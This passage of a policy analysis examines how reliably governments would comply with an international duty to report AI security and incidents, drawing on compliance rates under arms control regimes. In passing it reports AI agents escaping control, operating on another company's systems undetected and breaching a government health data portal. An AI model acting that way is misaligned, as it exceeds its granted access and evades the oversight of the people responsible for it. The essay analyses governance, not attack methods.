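The United States and China, whose reports would matter most, have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant sentences from both governments' statements. The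 quoted sentences contain no definition of an incident, no deadline and no reporting form.

The details were still missing when the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides would create a direct alert channel for serious incidents and share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the summit, Trump announced "joint guardrails" without saying what they would be, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The next round of the dialogue was set for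 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, gives the fullest list of what China and the United States would have to settle: which incidents a government must report, how quickly, what it must share, and what should happen if it doesn't comply. The last item is the most ambitious, since the Arms Trade Treaty and the North Korea sanctions attach no penalty to a missing report.

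Even a well-designed incident channel would be a poor place to report theft. It suits reports of an escaped AI agent, because the reporting government wants to show that it did not order an attack. But if an American company found that someone had copied its model weights and suspected a Chinese agency, Washington would hardly tell Beijing what it knew, because that would reveal how the company detected the theft. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident at all.

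### Reasons to expect better compliance

Poor or small states account for many of the missing reports in other regimes. Poverty and small size would hardly matter for AI, because few least developed countries or small island states are likely to host a frontier developer soon. The states that host one have large ministries and many specialists.

States with the capacity to report usually do, but not always. Among governments with chemical plants open to inspection, 92 per cent declared their industry on time. Among those with a Schedule 1 facility, only 75 per cent reported on their programmes for protection against chemical weapons, which nobody checks. France has trained staff and still sends its arms trade reports late. Capacity removes one cause of missing reports, but states may still fail to report because they give it low priority or want to keep the information secret.

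The information would also be easy to find, because a country has only a handful of frontier developers, and an official could start by calling them. The report would be easier to compile than a biological one, although data centres that rent out computing power would add to the work.

Governments can also make companies answer, which may be partly why chemical industry declarations arrive more reliably than reports on protection. But this argument is weakest at present in the United States, which has the most prominent developers. The federal order that made American companies report on how they protected their model weights lapsed in 2025, and the White House accord is voluntary. California can compel companies to report but cannot sign a treaty. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both Washington and Beijing would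 first need domestic systems requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Periodic security reports would need similar domestic requirements.

A shared fear of theft is a more doubtful reason for optimism. No government wants a criminal gang to obtain a model that can break into banks or help make a pathogen. Governments similarly did not want terrorists to obtain a nuclear weapon, and 96 per cent of states eventually reported under resolution 1540. But the common interest does not extend to stopping the attackers at the top two levels of RAND's scale, because these are leading states, some of which would be reading the reports. Governments might therefore say very little about spies in their reports, even if they write freely about criminals.

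### Reasons to expect worse compliance

A detailed security report could help a thief. It might show which data centre holds a model's weights, how many people can copy them, and which weaknesses the last test found. Governments have left out much less sensitive facts. The Netherlands, for example, did not give the number of F-16s it had sent to Ukraine. A general admission of weakness does less harm. Anthropic said publicly in 2025 that its strengthened protections were not meant to stop the most capable states, so the US government could probably say the same about American developers without telling China much it didn't already know.

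States may also have something to conceal. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. New American restrictions in November 2026 may change these shares. If the forecast were right, a Chinese report that described only legally obtained chips in China could be entirely true and still cover only about 60 per cent of the country's advanced computing power.

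Rented computing power raises a further problem, because two governments could each expect the other to report it, as may have happened with petroleum cargoes for North Korea. An AI agreement would have to say whether the duty falls on the state that hosts the machines or the home state of the company that rents them. The host is the better choice because its officials can visit the building, although the company's own government is more likely to know whose model is running there.

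AI security standards are vague and would soon be out of date. Resolution 1540's standards are also vague, but that does not seem to have stopped states from reporting. A vague duty may even be easier to report on, since almost any answer satisfies it. But vagueness makes reports less complete and accurate, because nobody can identify what is missing or contradict a state's claim that its security is effective. Questions can also become outdated if they are written into a text that needs consensus to change. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention last revised their reporting forms in 2011. A technical group could update AI questions every year, but governments would have to give it that power in advance.

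The hardest argument to answer is that outsiders would rarely notice a false report. Tankers are visible from space, rifle sales involve a buyer as well as a seller, and mines injure people, but outsiders have no comparable evidence of how many employees can copy a file. Harack and colleagues think satellites and intelligence operations are of limited use for learning what another state's computers are doing, and its internal access rules should be at least as hard to observe.

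Still, the secrecy is not complete. Hugging Face discovered OpenAI's agents on its systems before OpenAI knew they were there. Employees also change jobs, and Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work for a wide range of claims. Both would probably work better in the United States or Europe than in China, where an employee who contradicted an official report would take a much greater risk. A duty enforced mainly by leaks would therefore expose false American reports more often than false Chinese ones, and American officials would surely raise this before agreeing to such a duty.

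### A duty on all 193 UN members

The Security Council could impose a reporting duty on every UN member in one vote, but the United States could veto it. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that his government opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. A universal treaty could also create the duty, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

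The table below applies the reporting rates of two earlier regimes to 193 states to illustrate what might happen if the duty did exist. It is not a forecast.

| When the count takes place | At resolution 1540's rate | At the Arms Trade Treaty's rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the deadline | 52 reports (27%) | 85 reports (44%) |
| After three to seven months | 120 reports (62%) | 124 reports (64%) |
| Much later | 185 reports after 21 years (96%) | 133 reports after 15 months (69%) |

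(The treaty's rates are those for reports on trade in 2024. Its members chose to join, so the second column is probably too high for a duty imposed on everyone.)

Between 50 and 85 states would report on time, and about 120 would report within the first few months. Almost all states might eventually submit a one-off report, but annual reporting would probably level off at around two thirds of states.

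We could learn little about AI security from any of these totals. Suppose 12 of the 193 states have a frontier developer or a very large cluster of AI chips. If the other 181 all reported and the 12 did not, the submission rate would be 94 per cent. If only the 12 reported, the rate would be 6 per cent, but the reports would be far more useful. Even if 96 per cent of states reported, as under resolution 1540, the eight missing states could all be among the 12.

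A universal duty has some advantages that the rate does not capture. The group of 12 states will change as companies build data centres in new places, and a state that already has a reporting official is better prepared for its first one. States without developers also have reason to read the reports, because they can be victims. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and a channel between the United States and China does not help Australia. But 181 short reports would take up much of a small secretariat's time, and the 1540 Committee had only six experts in March 2026.

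### A duty on a dozen states

If only those 12 states had to report, the chance that all of them would do so matters more than the average reporting rate, because a thief needs only one copy of a model. If a company keeps its weights in three countries, the worst-guarded of the three determines how safe they are.

If each of the 12 states has the same chance of reporting and decides independently, the chance that all of them report is that chance raised to the 12th power. The rates below again come from other regimes.

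| Chance that each state reports | Source of the rate | Expected absentees | Chance that all 12 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | Arms trade reports after 15 months | 3.7 | 1% |
| 75% | Chemical protection reports from states with Schedule 1 facilities | 3.0 | 3% |
| 92% | Chemical industry declarations made on time by states with inspectable plants | 1.0 | 37% |
| 96% | Resolution 1540 after 21 years | 0.5 | 61% |
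| 99% | First reports under the Mine Ban Convention | 0.1 | 89% |

If each of the 12 states were 92 per cent likely to report, a rate that would be excellent in any other regime, at least one would probably fail to. For a 90 per cent chance that all 12 report, each would have to be just over 99 per cent likely to do so. Getting reports on time may be harder still. At the Arms Trade Treaty's on-time rate of 44 per cent, about five of the 12 would report on time, and all 12 would almost never do so. At the chemical industry's 92 per cent, which already counts only punctual declarations, about 11 would report on time.

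The assumption of independence is wrong. If China stopped reporting, the United States would probably stop too, and some of its allies might follow. For the same average reporting rate, this makes a complete set of reports more likely in any given year, because absences are concentrated in fewer years. But more states are missing in those years. Which states are missing also matters. If ten of 12 states report, the submission rate is 83 per cent, but if the missing two are the United States and China, the other ten reports will reassure hardly anyone.

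On the other hand, if only one state in a group of 12 failed to report, persuading it would be manageable. The other governments could raise the matter at every meeting, whereas a state that ignored resolution 2397 was one of more than a hundred that did. A small group could also start without the Security Council, perhaps as an addition to the American and Chinese incident channel. But the group would have to choose its members, and a government with a new data centre might prefer not to be included.

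### How the design could help

The simplest design has companies report to their own government, which passes the information on. The chemical industry declarations work this way, and they have the highest on-time rate of the regimes for which one is known. The government should set the companies' deadline well before its own, so that a late company doesn't make the country late. Developers already write security frameworks for California and model reports for the EU's AI Office. Reusing that text would save effort, as the tick-box on the arms trade form has for reporting to the UN Register.

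If reports pass through governments, a government may tone down one that embarrasses a national champion, or unknowingly forward a false one. It could also leave out its own military and intelligence systems, which no company would report on its behalf. The agreement would need a separate question about state-run projects, and many governments would answer it as briefly as Yemen reported under resolution 1540.

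A confidential annex would let governments give specific answers without publishing them, but allowing secrecy is not enough to get states to report. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can classify their reports on protection, and most still send nothing. Who can read the annex matters more. If every member state could read it, American and Chinese officials would leave out the specifics to keep them from each other's intelligence services. If only a small secretariat could read it, the secretariat would hold a list of weak points at the world's leading AI companies and become a target for spies. It would be safer to keep the details at the company, let a cleared reader examine them there, and send only a summary and a security level abroad.

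An outside auditor could be that reader. An auditor can compare a company's claims with its access logs, interview staff and hire a team to try to steal a dummy file. This would improve accuracy more than any change to the form. But a company that pays its auditor can choose a lenient one, and rival governments may not believe an auditor whom the reporting government appointed. They might accept one from a third country, or two from different countries. If the auditor answers only to the reporting government, compliance remains unverified for everyone else.

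If all 193 UN members had a duty to report, nil reports would be essential, because most members have no frontier developer and without a nil report nobody could distinguish them from a state that was hiding one. Nil reports would be nearly irrelevant if the duty covered only 12 states. Instead of just a tick, the form should ask for a specific claim, such as that the state hosts no cluster above a given number of chips, which sales records or power consumption might contradict. Rolling nil reports, which the UN Register allows, would be risky because a company can fill an empty building with chips within a year or two.

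Benefits could persuade the states in the middle to report. Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to states that join their agreement, and imposing sanctions on those that stay out. Exporters could similarly require a security report before selling large numbers of advanced chips, which would give countries that want the chips a strong reason to report on time. The best parallel is the Mine Ban Convention, where states that still need help clearing mines report much more often than the others.

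But offering chips in return for reports works only on states that need something from the exporters. The United States controls much of the supply, so other states can't use chips to get it to report, and China is trying to replace American chips with its own. A buyer that needs an export licence also has a reason to report whatever will get it one. So unless an auditor has to sign the reports, benefits are more likely to get states to report than to make them report honestly.

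### What to expect on each measure

If a dozen states all agreed to the duty, most would probably report. Ten or 11 reports within a year seems a reasonable guess, based on how capable governments treat their chemical industry declarations. Compliance could be much lower if a Security Council resolution imposed the duty on states against their wishes, as it was under resolution 2397. If all 193 UN members had to report annually, between 60 and 70 per cent probably would, and most of the others would have nothing to declare.

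Perhaps nine to 11 of the 12 states in the small group would report on time, a better record than in most of the six regimes, provided that domestic law gives companies an earlier deadline. Without such a law, officials would depend on voluntary answers from companies, and the Arms Trade Treaty's 44 per cent is a more realistic guide. Late reports would do more harm than they do under resolution 1540, because a developer can change its models and data centres several times in the years that some governments have taken to report.

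States' reports would be incomplete without a specific form and a reader they trusted. Fewer than a quarter of the Arms Trade Treaty's parties sent a detailed report for 2024, even though the treaty asked about weapons they had already sold. Most states would say less about defences they still rely on. They would probably describe their laws and their protections against criminals in some detail, but give only general assurances about their protections against foreign intelligence services.

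A mandatory duty would do least to improve the accuracy of reports. Most individual statements would probably be true, since a government can usually protect a secret by leaving it out. The false ones would be hard to find and would tend to concern state-run projects, smuggled chips and thefts that a government did not want to admit. A legal duty to report would not change a government's motives for concealing these things. Auditors with access to the companies' records might find some of the false statements, but the American and Chinese governments have not yet even agreed on what counts as an incident.
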